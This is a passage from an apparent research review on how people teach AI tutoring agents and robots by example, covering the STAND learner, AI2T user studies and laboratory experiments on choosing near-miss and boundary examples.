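| STAND with shrinkage | 92.8% | 86.4% |
| Decision tree | 88.6% | 85.8% |
| XGBoost | 84.8% | 88.6% |
| Random forest | 56.2% | 88.2% |

XGBoost, a popular method that builds decision trees in sequence, each focused on the earlier trees' errors, goes from third place to first, and the random forest goes from last to second. The gaps of two or three points in the right-hand column are too small to read much into, because each dataset was split only once and the smallest has about 20 test cases, so one case is worth nearly five percentage points. The random forest's rise from 56% to 88% is too large to explain that way.

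Unlike the synthetic test, the datasets have hundreds of examples, most of them are noisy, and no agent's proposals determined what went into them. Because of these differences, the comparison can't isolate the effect of scarce negatives. But it does show that a method's good record on ordinary data is a poor guide to how well it will learn preconditions from a short teaching session.

The researchers chose the 20% share of negatives and did not measure it in sessions with users. If the share in real sessions is closer to the 5% in the invented example above, the learners would have about a quarter as many negatives, and this test does not show whether STAND's lead would then grow or vanish. A fixed share also leaves out the feedback loop in which a better learner makes fewer mistakes and so receives fewer corrections.

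### Errors that come back

An agent that refits its rule after every mark may replace one arbitrary choice with another, so a mistake that the teacher expects to stay corrected can return. For example, the schoolteacher marks a wrong carry and the agent stops making it. Five problems later, an unrelated Yes leads the agent to choose differently among rules that fit the examples equally well, and the wrong carry returns. *Toward Stable Asymptotic Learning with Simulated Learners* (2021) reports that such agents have often failed to reach perfect performance even after considerable training, and this instability may be part of the reason.

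In the 2026 test, 7.3% of the decision tree's correct rejections became wrong acceptances after refitting, compared with 2.2% for STAND. A wrong acceptance produces a proposal that the teacher can mark No again, but when a correct step disappears from the proposals after refitting, nothing prompts the teacher to correct the error.

The 2024 version counted both kinds of reversal in simulated addition lessons, and there the comparison is less favourable to STAND:

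| Learner | Wrong steps that returned | Correct steps that disappeared | All reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAND | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0.53% |
| Decision tree | 1.48% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| XGBoost | 0.81% | 0.73% | 0.74% |
| Random forest | 0.98% | 1.37% | 1.28% |

STAND reintroduced fewer wrong steps than the decision tree but lost some correct ones, which the decision tree almost never did. The 2024 version reports that STAND did not improve on single trees overall. Tests in the 2026 version indicate that stronger shrinkage reduces reversals, so the later figures may be due more to the addition of shrinkage than to keeping every candidate rule.

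### Letting the agent pick the next problem

An agent that can detect where its candidate rules disagree can select problems that would resolve the disagreement. Weitekamp and colleagues present this as one of STAND's main uses. In the 2024 simulations, the agent chose from a pool of random problems. It worked through each problem in every way it classified as correct, scored the problem by its least certain step, and chose the problem with the lowest score. The simulation then replaced that problem and the half of the pool with the highest scores, so that problems with uncertain steps accumulated.

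Choosing its own problems helped STAND only after the 40th problem. By the 80th, it made nearly 50% fewer errors than when it was given problems at random. In fractions, the benefit became clear after the 60th problem. The researchers suggest that almost any new example is useful early in training, while later the agent needs particular edge cases. XGBoost did worse throughout when it chose problems by its own certainty, so a learner needs a reliable measure of its uncertainty to choose well.

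A typical AI2T session has 10 to 20 problems, so most teachers would stop long before the benefit begins. In the addition simulations, STAND's certainty score also becomes useful too late. Over all 100 problems, 57% of the changes in the score were in the right direction, up for correct steps and down for incorrect ones, but for the first 60 problems the share was below half. In the fractions simulations, the overall share was 79%. For the other two learners, it stayed just above 50% in both subjects.

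Choosing problems by the agent's certainty can also miss steps the agent wrongly leaves out, as grading does. A problem's score includes only the steps that the agent predicts are correct. If the agent wrongly omits a step and is confident about everything else, the problem looks easy and drops out of the pool. The score can therefore lead the agent to a carry it would make but is unsure about, while it may miss a carry the agent has rejected.

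### A simulated teacher for addition

In the AI2T simulations, Weitekamp and colleagues used a simulated teacher that never made a marking error, never omitted a demonstration, and gave the formula behind each demonstration. Each agent went through 100 random addition problems, and the researchers repeated this 40 times. An agent counted as complete if it proposed every correct next step and no incorrect ones throughout a holdout set of 100 problems.

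| Learner | Average after 20 problems | Average after 100 problems | Complete after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAND with process learning | 99.7% | 100% | 40 of 40 |
| STAND | 85.5% | 98.6% | 19 of 40 |
| Decision tree | 75.8% | 97.0% | 10 of 40 |
| XGBoost | 81.2% | 98.0% | 3 of 40 |
| Random forest | 64.2% | 95.5% | 0 of 40 |

The averages are percentages of the situations in the holdout problems that the agent handles entirely correctly. XGBoost has a better average than the decision tree but produces a complete tutor less than a third as often. It was nearly right in almost every run but entirely right in very few, as one would expect from a learner that masters the ordinary columns and keeps missing a few unusual ones. XGBoost also reweights its examples during training, which evidently wasn't enough to fix the problem, although the simulations didn't test reweighting separately. The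 researchers suspect that the random forest's resampling dropped important edge cases.

A set of 100 random problems almost always includes the nine-and-one column, so bad luck in the choice of problems explains little of this. By the end, nearly every agent had seen the case in its lessons, yet most of those without process learning were still incomplete. A large part of the gap therefore came from the learner. The simulations don't show exactly how large, because the learners received different examples. They worked through random problems with the same teacher, but the teacher marked each learner's own proposals.

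*Process learning*, which raised the number of complete tutors from 19 to 40, organises separate steps into a procedure. Agents without it must learn the order of steps from negative examples. Earlier agents added the columns in the wrong order until users corrected them, often across dozens of problems. With process learning, the agent starts with the exact order of the first demonstration and relaxes it only when it meets an acceptable alternative. It therefore no longer depends on negative examples, which grading is bad at producing.

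This strategy does not help with every task. In fraction arithmetic, where the preconditions are simpler, STAND produced 38 complete tutors out of 40 both with and without process learning, and the decision tree also produced 38. The strategy also shifts the teacher's work toward demonstration, because an agent that starts with a strict order is less likely to propose wrong steps but more likely to leave out permissible ones. It learns the missing steps from demonstrations, which the simulated teacher never forgot to give.

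The other 2026 results with agents also rely on a perfect teacher. For a game in which several characters with different abilities must bring orbs back to a tower, the researchers took a complete set of working rules, removed the preconditions, and used the original rules to grade the agent's attempts to relearn those preconditions. This is a clean test of the learner, but it assumes that the teacher could have written the answer down, and not all human users of AI2T managed to build complete tutors.

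### Steps that the agent leaves out

The 2026 STAND paper treats a wrongly withheld action as easy to repair, because the teacher can demonstrate it. The 2024 version described wrong proposals as hard to miss and easy to fix, but such omissions as harder to notice and slightly slower to fix.

When the agent gets stuck, the schoolteacher sees an unfinished problem and can easily supply the next step. A gap is harder to notice when the agent proposes only one of two equally correct steps. If it proposes the digit in a column but not the carried 1, the schoolteacher can click Yes and move on, and the agent may then propose the 1 as its next step. The sum comes out right and the session contains no errors, but the finished tutor will reject a pupil who writes the 1 first.

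Fractions offer more room for this. Converting two fractions to a common denominator takes four steps, which a pupil may do in any of 24 orders. An agent that knows only one order solves every problem correctly. A teacher who checks only what is on the screen would answer Yes to all its proposals, but the agent would still reject the work of pupils who followed any of the other 23 orders.

Weitekamp and colleagues point out that marking only the first correct step is reasonable for training an agent that only has to solve problems, since one correct route is enough, but not for training a tutor. AI2T's on-screen prompt about missing steps can't list them, because the agent's current rule has rejected them or never produced them, so the teacher has to think of them unaided.

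## Laboratory experiments: which examples people choose, with and without guidance

Unlike AI2T's simulated teacher, people forget to add missing steps. To find out what people leave out, experimenters give them a rule to teach, let them choose the examples, and compare their choices with the ones that are best in theory. For a rule with a single dividing line, those are the two cases closest to the line, one on each side.

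### Teaching a robot what people can pick up

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot "graspability", meaning whether someone can pick an object up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photo cards of 31 common objects along a ruler, from a building at one end to a toothbrush at the other, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. They then left the room briefly, supposedly so that the robot could look at the row of cards. When they came back, they taught it by holding up one card at a time and saying whether the object was graspable. The instructions asked them to use as few cards as they felt necessary.

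Nobody started near the dividing line. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with another object away from the line. In interviews afterwards, most said they had wanted to start with clear examples. Lessons had about eight cards on average and 15 at most.

Khan and colleagues sorted the lessons into three strategies:

| Strategy | What the teacher did | People |
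|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Began with objects from the two ends and worked towards the line | 14 |
| Linear | Moved along the row in one direction | 14 |
| Positive-only | Showed only graspable objects | 3 |

The researchers sorted the lessons roughly, mostly by whether the first two cards had different labels (extreme) or the same label (linear). All three teachers who gave only positive examples were among the 16 people who could talk freely to the robot. The other 15 could say only "graspable" or "not graspable". The researchers suggest that these three teachers felt they had explained the rule in words and didn't need negative examples. That is plausible, but three people are very few, and all three would fall in the larger group about one time in eight by chance alone.

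The extreme teachers moved closer to the boundary as the lesson went on, with the gap narrowing between their closest graspable and ungraspable examples. Participants didn't know that the robot neither learned nor responded, and only followed movement in the room with its gaze. Teachers therefore never saw a mistake that might have sent them to the boundary, and had no sign that the robot had understood. The experiment is good evidence of where people start, but much weaker evidence of where they would stop with a robot that responded.

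### Why clear examples may be sensible

Khan and colleagues defend extreme examples by arguing that the more irrelevant features a learner may rely on, the further apart the first two examples should be. Zhu makes the same argument in the 2012 paper described earlier. A building and a toothbrush, for example, differ in many ways besides graspability.

In their model, the learner looks at one feature at a time and picks at random among the single-feature rules that fit the examples. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the true line is at ½ on the relevant one. The teacher shows a positive example at *a* and a negative example at *b*. Let *c* be the sum of the differences between the two examples on all the irrelevant features. The learner's expected error is then

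[(½ − *b*)² + (*a* − ½)² + *c*] / [2(*a* − *b* + *c*)].

A learner that has settled on an irrelevant feature is wrong half the time, which is more often than one that uses the right feature but draws the line inexactly. The best positive example is at 0.94 when there are ten features in all, where *c* averages 3, and at 0.99 when there are a hundred.

The best next pair moves inwards as the lesson continues, but slowly. With a hundred features and equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the formulas put the seventh and eighth examples at about 0.77 and 0.23. A teacher who followed this plan and stopped after eight cards, the average in the experiment, would leave about half the range undecided on the one feature that matters. The argument is also a reconstruction of the participants' thinking. They spoke of clear examples, and the researchers say only that the participants may have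 had many features in mind, perhaps without realising it.

### Houses and ice creams

A year earlier, Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), had tested people with a robot that did learn. Simon, a humanoid robot, had to recognise a "house", which was a pink paper triangle above a paper square. The size of the pieces and the colour of the square didn't matter. Five examples, two houses and three near misses, are enough to teach this rule. Participants could also test Simon at any time by asking whether a pair of shapes was a house.

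Of the 24 teachers, 22 began with a house. Most of the teachers' positive examples gave Simon new information, but only about a third of their negative examples were as informative as a near miss can be. The rest either ruled out nothing or changed several relevant features at once. Six people gave examples that fully determined the rule. Ten stopped while Simon still misjudged some shapes, which they could have found out by asking.

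In a second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated Simon the house and then an ice cream (a circle above a yellow triangle). Before they taught the ice cream, the researchers asked ten of them to use as few examples and questions as possible. They told the other ten that the best strategy was to show an ice cream, show another with everything irrelevant changed, and then change the relevant properties one by one.

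| Lesson | Pinned down the rule | Simon judged every case correctly |
|---|---|---|
| House, no advice | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Ice cream, asked to be efficient | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Ice cream, given the strategy | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Simon can classify every case correctly before the examples have narrowed the possible rules to one, because it goes by the majority of the rules that remain. People who were trying to be efficient chose no better examples than before and probably stopped too soon.

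The people who had the strategy did well with positive examples, but in their near misses they kept changing the same property. They changed only one at a time, as instructed, but a teacher might show a green cone, then a pink one, then an orange one. These examples show three times that the cone has to be yellow but never that it has to be a triangle. The strategy still saved time. Teachers who got Simon to judge everything correctly needed three examples on average, compared with six for the house. Each group had ten people, and everyone did a practice round beforehand, so small differences in the table mean little. However, the trouble with near misses turned up again in a much larger experiment.

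### Instructions for making near misses

The cartoon faces from the theory section come from the 2014 paper by Cakmak and Thomaz, which reports four experiments on what they call teaching guidance. In the first, 160 people recruited online taught a robot a type of face. The faces had 8 or 16 features, of which 2, 4 or 8 mattered, depending on the group. The screen highlighted the relevant features and labelled every example correctly, so the teachers only had to decide which faces to show.

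Half of the participants received no advice but were told that whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples would get a bonus. The other half received step-by-step instructions for the strategy from the ice-cream lesson, with a reminder to restore each relevant feature before changing the next.

Only 17 of the 80 unguided teachers ever taught the robot the exact concept, compared with 41 of the 80 guided ones. After the smallest number of examples that could have been enough, the robot's average accuracy was 0.39 without guidance and 0.82 with it. "Not sure" counts as a failure here, so at 0.39 the robot mostly couldn't answer, rather than answering wrongly. The guided teachers were still ahead when they chose to stop.

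One of the unguided teachers taught perfectly, and his description of what he did matches the best strategy. Eighteen others described parts of it. Sixteen said they tested the robot as they went, and some of these gave an example only when it answered "Not sure". Looking for gaps this way is a reasonable substitute for knowing the strategy, but it took a lot of time, and it only works if the learner reports when it is unsure.

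Even with guidance, 39 of 80 teachers fell short of the goal. Near misses were the hardest examples to supply. All 14 people who reported difficulty following the instructions pointed to the steps for making negative examples. They had to remember the original face, change it back each time and keep track of which features they had already switched. Another 57 said they had no problems, but only 17 of the 80 carried out the strategy perfectly, so at least 40 people made mistakes without noticing. Cakmak and Thomaz attribute this to limits of memory and attention, since the participants had understood what to do. If they are right, a screen that keeps earlier examples and lets the teacher edit a copy would help more than a better explanation. Office software could easily provide a copy of yesterday's invoice with one field changed.

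They also propose that the person give the two positive examples, which people find easy, and that the program then change one feature at a time and ask about each result. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) describes a similar approach, in which a labelling system generates contrasting examples for the user to judge, so that the user only has to recognise near misses rather than invent them.

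The second experiment replaced the steps with looser advice to make the angry faces as different from one another as possible and the other faces almost angry. The 40 people given this advice taught better than unguided teachers but not as well as those given the steps. Several couldn't tell how many faces to show or when they had finished, so knowing what a good negative example looks like was of limited use to them.

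### Picking from a set and inventing from nothing

The other two experiments in the 2014 paper used a *nearest-neighbour* learner, which gives each new case the label of the most similar example it has seen. In the third experiment, 40 people taught it to recognise polar bears from a set of 50 photographs, half of them showing bears. The instructions explained that the learner compared only colours and where they appeared in the picture. Half the teachers also received advice to choose bears that looked like other animals and other animals that looked like bears.

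Unguided teachers mostly chose a few typical bears. Guided teachers chose a wider range of photographs, including more animals standing in snow and more seals against blue water. After five examples, the guided teachers' learners were more accurate, but by the end both groups' learners were close to perfect. There were only 50 photographs, so a teacher who chose badly could make up for it by labelling more of them.

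Guided teachers also often chose a particular panda. People see a panda as similar to a polar bear, but this one was not a borderline case for a learner that compared colours. A teacher can therefore follow the advice faithfully and still choose examples that are near misses to a person but not to the learner.

In the fourth experiment, 40 people taught the learner to recognise the Greek letter alpha by drawing alphas and other shapes with a mouse. Cakmak and Thomaz then tested it on letters drawn by other people. This time the guided teachers were still clearly ahead at the end, and they took less time. The need to invent examples may not fully explain this result, because the two tasks differ in several ways and the drawings were messier data than the photographs. But teachers who draw their own examples can include only the borderline cases they think of, whereas anyone working through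 a fixed set eventually comes across the ones it contains.

### Car prices, with and without a lesson for the teacher

Suh and colleagues recruited 481 people for the two car-buying tasks described earlier, in which a robot assistant has to learn either a ceiling of $19,000 or a range from $1,260 to $1,360. Participants knew which kind of rule the robot was looking for and were asked to give as few examples as possible. The researchers excluded 59 people who had labelled any price wrongly, so the results describe careful teachers. Among those who received no teaching advice, the outcomes were:

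| Task | Who chose the prices | Taught with the minimum | Used more than the minimum | Stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The person | 12 of 38 | 11 | 15 |
| Ceiling | The person, then the program | 19 of 38 | 19 | none |
| Range | The person | 12 of 37 | 3 | 22 |
| Range | The person, then the program | 12 of 31 | 19 | none |

In the mixed arrangement, where the program asks about prices that the person's examples don't settle, teaching the ceiling took an average of 6.6 examples and teaching the range took 13.1. When the program chose every price, the averages were 14 and 26.

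The mixed arrangement didn't lead people to choose better prices for the ceiling. Of the 38 people who taught it alone, 20 began with the right pair, $19,000 and $19,001, but eight of them then added examples they didn't need. The program would have ended the lesson after that pair.

More than half of these teachers started at the boundary, while none of the 31 graspability teachers did. Khan and colleagues had predicted that people would start there if the examples had no irrelevant features, and a price has none. The comparison doesn't test this prediction cleanly, because the car buyers also had an exact limit in front of them and knew what kind of rule the robot could learn. But it does show people are willing to start with borderline cases, even when teaching a robot.

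The range was harder to teach. It needs a near miss at each end, and 22 of 37 people stopped before the robot could have worked out both limits. Some participants misunderstood what the robot needed. One had already given four examples that were enough, then added a price from the middle of the range. Another set the $19,000 ceiling and then gave a lower price "to show you can go down". Extra typical examples do no harm by themselves, but a teacher who thinks they are necessary may believe that the robot is learning the limits from them.

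Some groups first received a short lesson in teaching. One version showed the right examples for a different limit, such as marking $20,000 as acceptable and $20,001 as not acceptable for a ceiling of $20,000. For the range, another version explained step by step what each example rules out and included three short quizzes. More people taught with the minimum set of examples after either version than without a lesson, and the explanation worked better than the sample solutions. Several people's comments suggest that they had just copied the sample's pattern. Copying is enough when the next rule has the same form, but it probably wouldn't help someone move from car prices to a rule with three conditions.

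In the same experiment, people who chose their own prices gave 2.8 examples a minute, while people who answered the program's questions labelled 17.3. Both kinds of session took about a minute, so counting examples understates the effort of choosing a good set. However, people mislabelled only 2.2% of the prices they entered themselves, compared with 4% of those the program asked about.

### Teachers who choose boundary cases unprompted

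In some experiments, people look like much better teachers. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked 39 people to help teach a friend four text patterns, such as a five-digit postcode or a string that begins and ends with square brackets. Participants could write as many examples as they liked, including strings that didn't fit the pattern. They received no advice on teaching and no extra pay for being helpful.

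They gave nearly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and the negative ones were usually almost right. For the brackets, one person wrote "[re7a8", leaving out the closing bracket. Teachers often made a negative example by slightly editing a positive one, such as changing 12345 to 1234. The face teachers found near misses like these hard to produce, but editing a short piece of text is easier because the original stays on the page.

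Close negatives don't always rule out every wrong rule. One person taught the bracket rule with three pairs: [dog] and dog, [cat] and cat, [123] and 123. Every negative example lacks both brackets, so "begins with a bracket" also fits all six strings. Another person included both "ksuen]" and "[skfhme5", which rules that out. For words ending in *s*, someone gave only "123ds" and "456gs", which would also fit a rule that allows an *s* anywhere. Ouyang and Frank showed each set to ten other people, who often worked out the rule, though success varied a lot between rules and between sets. They measured how close the negatives were and whether human learners guessed the rule, but did not count how many sets logically excluded every other rule.

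Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, found that people chose informative examples in a simpler task. Eighteen students saw a series of rectangles on a screen and clicked on two points for each, inside or outside it, to help a learner guess where it was. After adjustment for the area available, 97% of the outside points were close to the edge and 87% of the inside points were in the corners. The students could see the rectangle, so they could make a near miss with one click just outside its edge.

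Two points can't fix a rectangle for a learner that keeps every rule that fits. By Goldman and Kearns's count, that takes six. But they can be enough for a learner that knows the teacher is trying to help. In the model tested by Shafto and colleagues, a teacher with rule *h* in mind chooses examples *d* with probability

*P*(teacher picks *d* | *h*) ∝ *P*(learner infers *h* | *d*)^*α*.

If *α* is zero, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the rule. The larger *α* is, the more strongly the teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right answer. The learner assumes that the teacher chooses this way. If a helpful teacher marks two points inside a rectangle, the points are probably at opposite corners, because a teacher with a larger rectangle in mind would have placed them further apart.

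Other students played the learner, and they reasoned much as the model predicts. They drew rectangles with the two positive points in the corners when they believed a teacher had chosen those points, but not when they had picked the points themselves. A person can leave out the negative examples and still be understood if the learner assumes, as these students did, that a teacher chose the examples.

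The number of examples people are allowed to give also affects which ones they choose. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, had 24 adults teach imaginary trainees to recognise alien species, each of which varied smoothly between two forms. When allowed one picture, people chose the exact midpoint most often, in 26% of trials, and each of the two endpoints in 12.5%. When allowed two or three, they chose pictures much further apart than chance would produce. The most popular pair was the two endpoints, and the most popular trio added the midpoint. Shafto and colleagues saw something similar when 28 people chose three lines to show how line lengths varied. About half chose one short, one medium and one long line.

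So people may choose a single typical example more because of a tight limit than because of a fixed preference for typical cases. However, every picture and line they could choose was a positive example, so neither task tested whether they would have shown something just outside the category.

### Does the imagined learner explain the difference?

People may teach a machine as they would teach a person, with examples that suit a human mind rather than the program. There is good evidence that these habits suit human learners. In *Teaching by Examples* (1997), people typically began with several ideal positive cases, followed them with an ideal negative one, and then gave borderline cases. When the researchers tested different sequences on 60 learners, this one worked better than the others, including those that concentrated on borderline cases.

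Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, reached a similar result with necklaces of orange and green beads. Each of 151 teachers had to convey three short bead patterns with a single ten-bead necklace, and they made simpler necklaces than chance would produce. Simplicity helps because a simpler necklace fits fewer wrong sets of patterns. For example, if the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the two colours, the simple necklace 0000000111 also fits 13 wrong sets, while 0001100011 fits 46. In a second experiment with 295 people, learners did better with the teachers' necklaces than with those from a model of ideal teaching. This seems to be partly because people expect a necklace to be read from left to right.

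A tidy example can therefore be the informative one, so choosing a plain example isn't necessarily lazy. Tidy examples don't work for every rule, though, since a tidy sum like 222 + 222 excludes neither of the two carrying rules.

Cakmak and Thomaz also suspect that their participants pictured a humanlike learner. Many changed the irrelevant features of a face one at a time, which would help a person who can't follow several changes at once but wastes examples on a program that can.

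Still, whether people picture a human or a machine can't fully explain the results. The car buyers were teaching a robot, and over half of those with a price ceiling to teach went straight to it, while the teachers in the 1997 experiment were teaching people and left the borderline cases until last. How easily a teacher can create a borderline example seems at least as important. A teacher can reach the boundary of a price, a rectangle or a text pattern by changing a dollar, a click or a character, but can't adjust a photograph of a building to make the building only just too big to pick up.

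The experiments also measure different things. Khan and colleagues recorded where people began. Ouyang and Frank, and Shafto and colleagues, looked at how close the negative examples were to the boundary. Cakmak and Thomaz, and Suh and colleagues, tested whether the whole set of examples was enough, and most unguided teachers either failed that test or used more examples than they needed. These findings are compatible because people can know that a near miss is useful, supply a couple of good ones, and still leave out the one needed to teach a particular condition.

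None of these experiments gave everyone the same task and told half of them that they were teaching a person and the other half a machine, so they can't isolate the effect of what kind of learner people imagine.

Changing how the learner interprets examples could be part of the remedy. Ouyang and Frank gave their participants' examples to two programs, one of which assumed that a helpful teacher had chosen them. At best, this assumption raised the probability of the right pattern from 0.25 to 0.8, and at worst it made no difference. The test was easy in that the programs had to choose among only three candidates for each pattern. The assumption can also backfire, because if the teacher forgot an exception, the learner may take its absence as a sign that there isn't one.

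None of the learners in these experiments was a language model. Because a language model is trained on so much human writing, it might interpret a teacher's examples more as a friend would than as the face-learning program did. If so, the low scores for unguided teachers would overstate the problem for today's agents. But a language model might just as easily fill gaps in the examples with confident guesses. These experiments can't show which is more likely.

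### When the teacher already knows the rule

In all the tests of boundary cases, the teachers knew the answer before they began. The face experiment highlighted the features that mattered, the car buyers could read the exact limits in their instructions, and the rectangle was on the screen. The graspability teachers set their own boundary, but they had to sort and label every object before teaching.

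This helps in testing whether people can turn a rule into good examples, because forgetting the rule can't explain why 63 of 80 unguided teachers failed to pin down a face. But it also means these studies cannot show what people forget, or how they teach a rule they haven't finished deciding. For example, an office manager may have no policy on a 55-euro claim with a missing receipt until one arrives. The experiments also provide little evidence about rare cases, because the teacher could set any feature with a click, so an unusual face took no more effort to recall than a common one.

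People at work will not necessarily do worse. They have more to remember, but they know the job and have to live with the results, whereas the online participants in the 2014 experiments received 40 or 50 cents for a session of 10 to 20 minutes.

People who label their own data seem to know some of its edge cases in advance and discover others. In the user study for *Co-DETECT* (2025), a system that uses language models to flag edge cases in text, 70% of participants said they already knew of some in the data they planned to label, and 80% said they usually find them by reading through part of the data by hand. The group was small and included five of the paper's co-authors, so the percentages are only a rough guide. These people had to decide what the rule should be as part of the labelling, whereas the laboratory tasks gave the teacher a rule from the start.

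## User studies: what people correct, overlook and never test

Everyone who trained AI2T or its predecessor already knew how to add in columns, so they had a settled rule to teach. But they also had to grade what the agent proposed, supply what it left out and decide when it had learned enough. As in the simulations, Weitekamp and colleagues scored the resulting agents by *completeness*, the share of situations within a problem in which an agent allows every correct next step and no wrong one.

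### Approving the first correct step

In the 2020 study, Weitekamp and colleagues recruited ten master's and doctoral students of educational technology. The students taught an earlier agent the 11 assigned addition problems, then repeated some or made up others until they thought the agent was finished or time ran out, usually after 45 minutes. The test covered those 11 problems and 12 new ones. Median completeness was 92%. Most participants believed their agent had reached a perfect score, but none had, although three came within two percentage points. The researchers could train a complete agent in about 20 minutes, so the agent was capable of learning the task.

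The assigned problems already included columns that reach ten only because of a carried 1, so the shortfall can't be due to people failing to think of that case. A more likely cause is how they graded the agent's steps. At first, most answered Yes or No only to the first step the agent proposed. Clicking Yes also applied that step and advanced the problem, so any other proposals stayed ungraded. Some participants also forgot to demonstrate correct steps that the agent hadn't proposed.

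An agent that learned only one correct route through each problem could have scored at most 55% on the new problems, because the other 45% of situations lie on alternative routes. Participants did much better, but a researcher explained what the agent needed when someone kept grading only the first proposal or kept forgetting missing steps. Teachers working alone would probably have scored lower.

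The screen design was partly responsible for proposals being left ungraded. Participants who mainly used the separate tick and cross buttons, which didn't advance the problem to the next step, usually graded every proposal. They chose those buttons themselves, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that people will grade the alternatives if the same click doesn't also advance the problem. Wrong marks were harder to correct because participants usually didn't notice them and the agent gave a later correction no more weight than the original mistake. A user might have to repeat the right mark several times.

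### Two versions of AI2T

Weitekamp and colleagues then ran two studies of AI2T with ten people each. Most were graduate students, and at least six of the ten in the second study were not programmers. Participants taught addition and then fraction arithmetic, thinking aloud as they worked. They stopped when they believed the agent would handle any new problem correctly. The researchers suggested varied problems and told them to continue at least until the agent seemed to have stopped making mistakes, but otherwise refused to advise them on when to stop. The researchers tested each agent on 100 new problems.

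| Result | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete in addition | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Median completeness in addition | 95% | 100% |
| Complete in fractions | 2 of 8 | 5 of 10 |
| Median completeness in fractions | 89% | 99% |

Two people in the first study spent so long on addition that they never started fractions. Across both studies, participants declared 38 agents finished, but 20 of them were unfinished.

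In the first version, every order of the four steps for converting fractions appeared as a separate path. Most participants tried to grade all the paths, which some found tedious, while others jumped between situations and left proposals ungraded. The second version added process learning, which organises steps into a procedure, and grouped steps that a pupil may take in any order. It also had a new panel that listed all the agent's proposals and moved to the next one after each mark. With the panel, people consistently graded everything before they moved on.

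The habit of approving one step and ignoring the rest seems to depend heavily on how the program collects feedback. It is unclear how much this contributed to the better results, because process learning was introduced at the same time. The first study also used an easier form of addition, in which pupils write a 0 when there is nothing to carry, so the improvement in addition may be larger than the table suggests.

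### Teaching mistakes and early stopping

Five people in the second study failed to produce a complete fractions tutor, for what appear to be two different reasons:

| User | Completeness in addition | Completeness in fractions | Fraction problems taught | Likely cause in fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 40% | 9 | Teaching mistakes |
| 8 | 89% | 39% | 14 | Teaching mistakes |
| 3 | 100% | 96% | 16 | Stopped too early |
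| 4 | 100% | 89% | 13 | Stopped too early |
| 6 | 100% | 99% | 10 | Stopped too early |

Users 5 and 8 also left mistakes uncorrected when teaching addition. One of the more damaging mistakes was demonstrating a wrong step or accepting a wrong formula as correct. The agent then learned a bad skill, which it could keep applying to new problems. AI2T had no button for removing a skill, so the user had to find and delete every example that supported it. Covering more cases wouldn't have fixed this, so these two failures shouldn't count as evidence that people leave out edge cases.

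Weitekamp and colleagues reviewed the screen recordings for users 3, 4 and 6, found no mistakes that the users had missed, and concluded that the three had probably taught too few problems. These three users taught 13 problems on average, compared with 18 for the five successful users. But user 7 produced a complete tutor with 14 problems while user 3 fell short with 16, so the choice of problems must matter as well as the number. The paper doesn't report which steps the three users' agents got wrong, but edge cases are a reasonable guess, since the agents handled most situations correctly.

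Which of the two causes matters more depends on whether one measures lost completeness or counts incomplete tutors. Users 5 and 8 account for nearly nine-tenths of the completeness lost in fractions, but early stopping accounts for three of the five incomplete tutors. A school that wanted a roughly usable tutor should worry about the problem behind Users 5 and 8's results, but it would have to solve both problems to get a tutor that never rejects a pupil's correct step.

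A teacher can easily stop too early. Suppose an agent handles 99% of situations correctly and each problem contains eight situations. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the teacher has a 67% chance of seeing five flawless problems in a row. The researchers' advice to continue until the agent seemed to have stopped making mistakes can't prevent this.

### Supplied problems and chosen problems

In the second study, everyone began addition with the same seven problems and then chose their own. In fractions, they chose every problem themselves. The eight people who avoided lasting mistakes all produced complete addition tutors, usually after about 11 problems, but only five of them also produced a complete fractions tutor. The whole difference between the two tasks comes from users 3, 4 and 6, who produced a complete tutor only when they started from a prepared set.

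This is what one would expect if people overlook cases that a prepared set contains, but the subject changed along with the source of the problems. A teacher has to cover three procedures for fractions, since a pupil may have to multiply, add directly, or convert and then add. Fractions also always came second, when people had more practice but were perhaps more tired. Someone who had just finished teaching addition in 11 problems might have assumed that fractions would take no more.

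In the simulations, which used a perfect teacher and random problems, AI2T averaged 99.7% on fractions after 20 problems. The eight users who made no lasting mistakes averaged 98% after about 16. These scores are too close, and the lesson lengths too different, to show that people chose worse problems than random selection would have provided. Giving a random half of the participants a prepared set of fraction problems would test this idea directly.

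### Showing the teacher what the agent is unsure about

AI2T's certainty scores could have shown people that they were stopping too soon. In the first study the scores appeared only on a diagram of solution paths, and nobody mentioned noticing them. In the second they also appeared in the new panel, but the researchers deliberately didn't point them out. Five of the ten participants noticed them, and four used them to decide when to stop. Three of those four produced complete tutors in both subjects, compared with two of the six who didn't use the scores.

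One user said that without the low scores, "I definitely would have stopped teaching it earlier". This is good evidence that the scores changed one person's decision. The comparison between groups is much weaker evidence. If the scores made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would still occur about one time in four. The gap could also arise if careful people are more likely both to notice a small number on the screen and to teach well.

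The fourth person who used the scores was user 4, whose fractions tutor reached only 89%. User 4 knew that AI2T had recently begun to need fewer examples, and Weitekamp and colleagues suspect that this knowledge made the user overconfident. Teachers may also miss errors if they accept scores slightly below 100%. In the addition simulations, about 7% of the actions that scored 90% or more were wrong, compared with 0.2% of those that scored 100%.

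Li, Whiteson and colleagues did assign people at random in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), and their results are less encouraging. Participants trained an agent to play Tetris at home for up to a week, pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. One group saw a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty about its moves, a second saw how many lines it had cleared in each game, and a third saw neither.

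| Display | People | Amount of feedback | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | Baseline | 927 |
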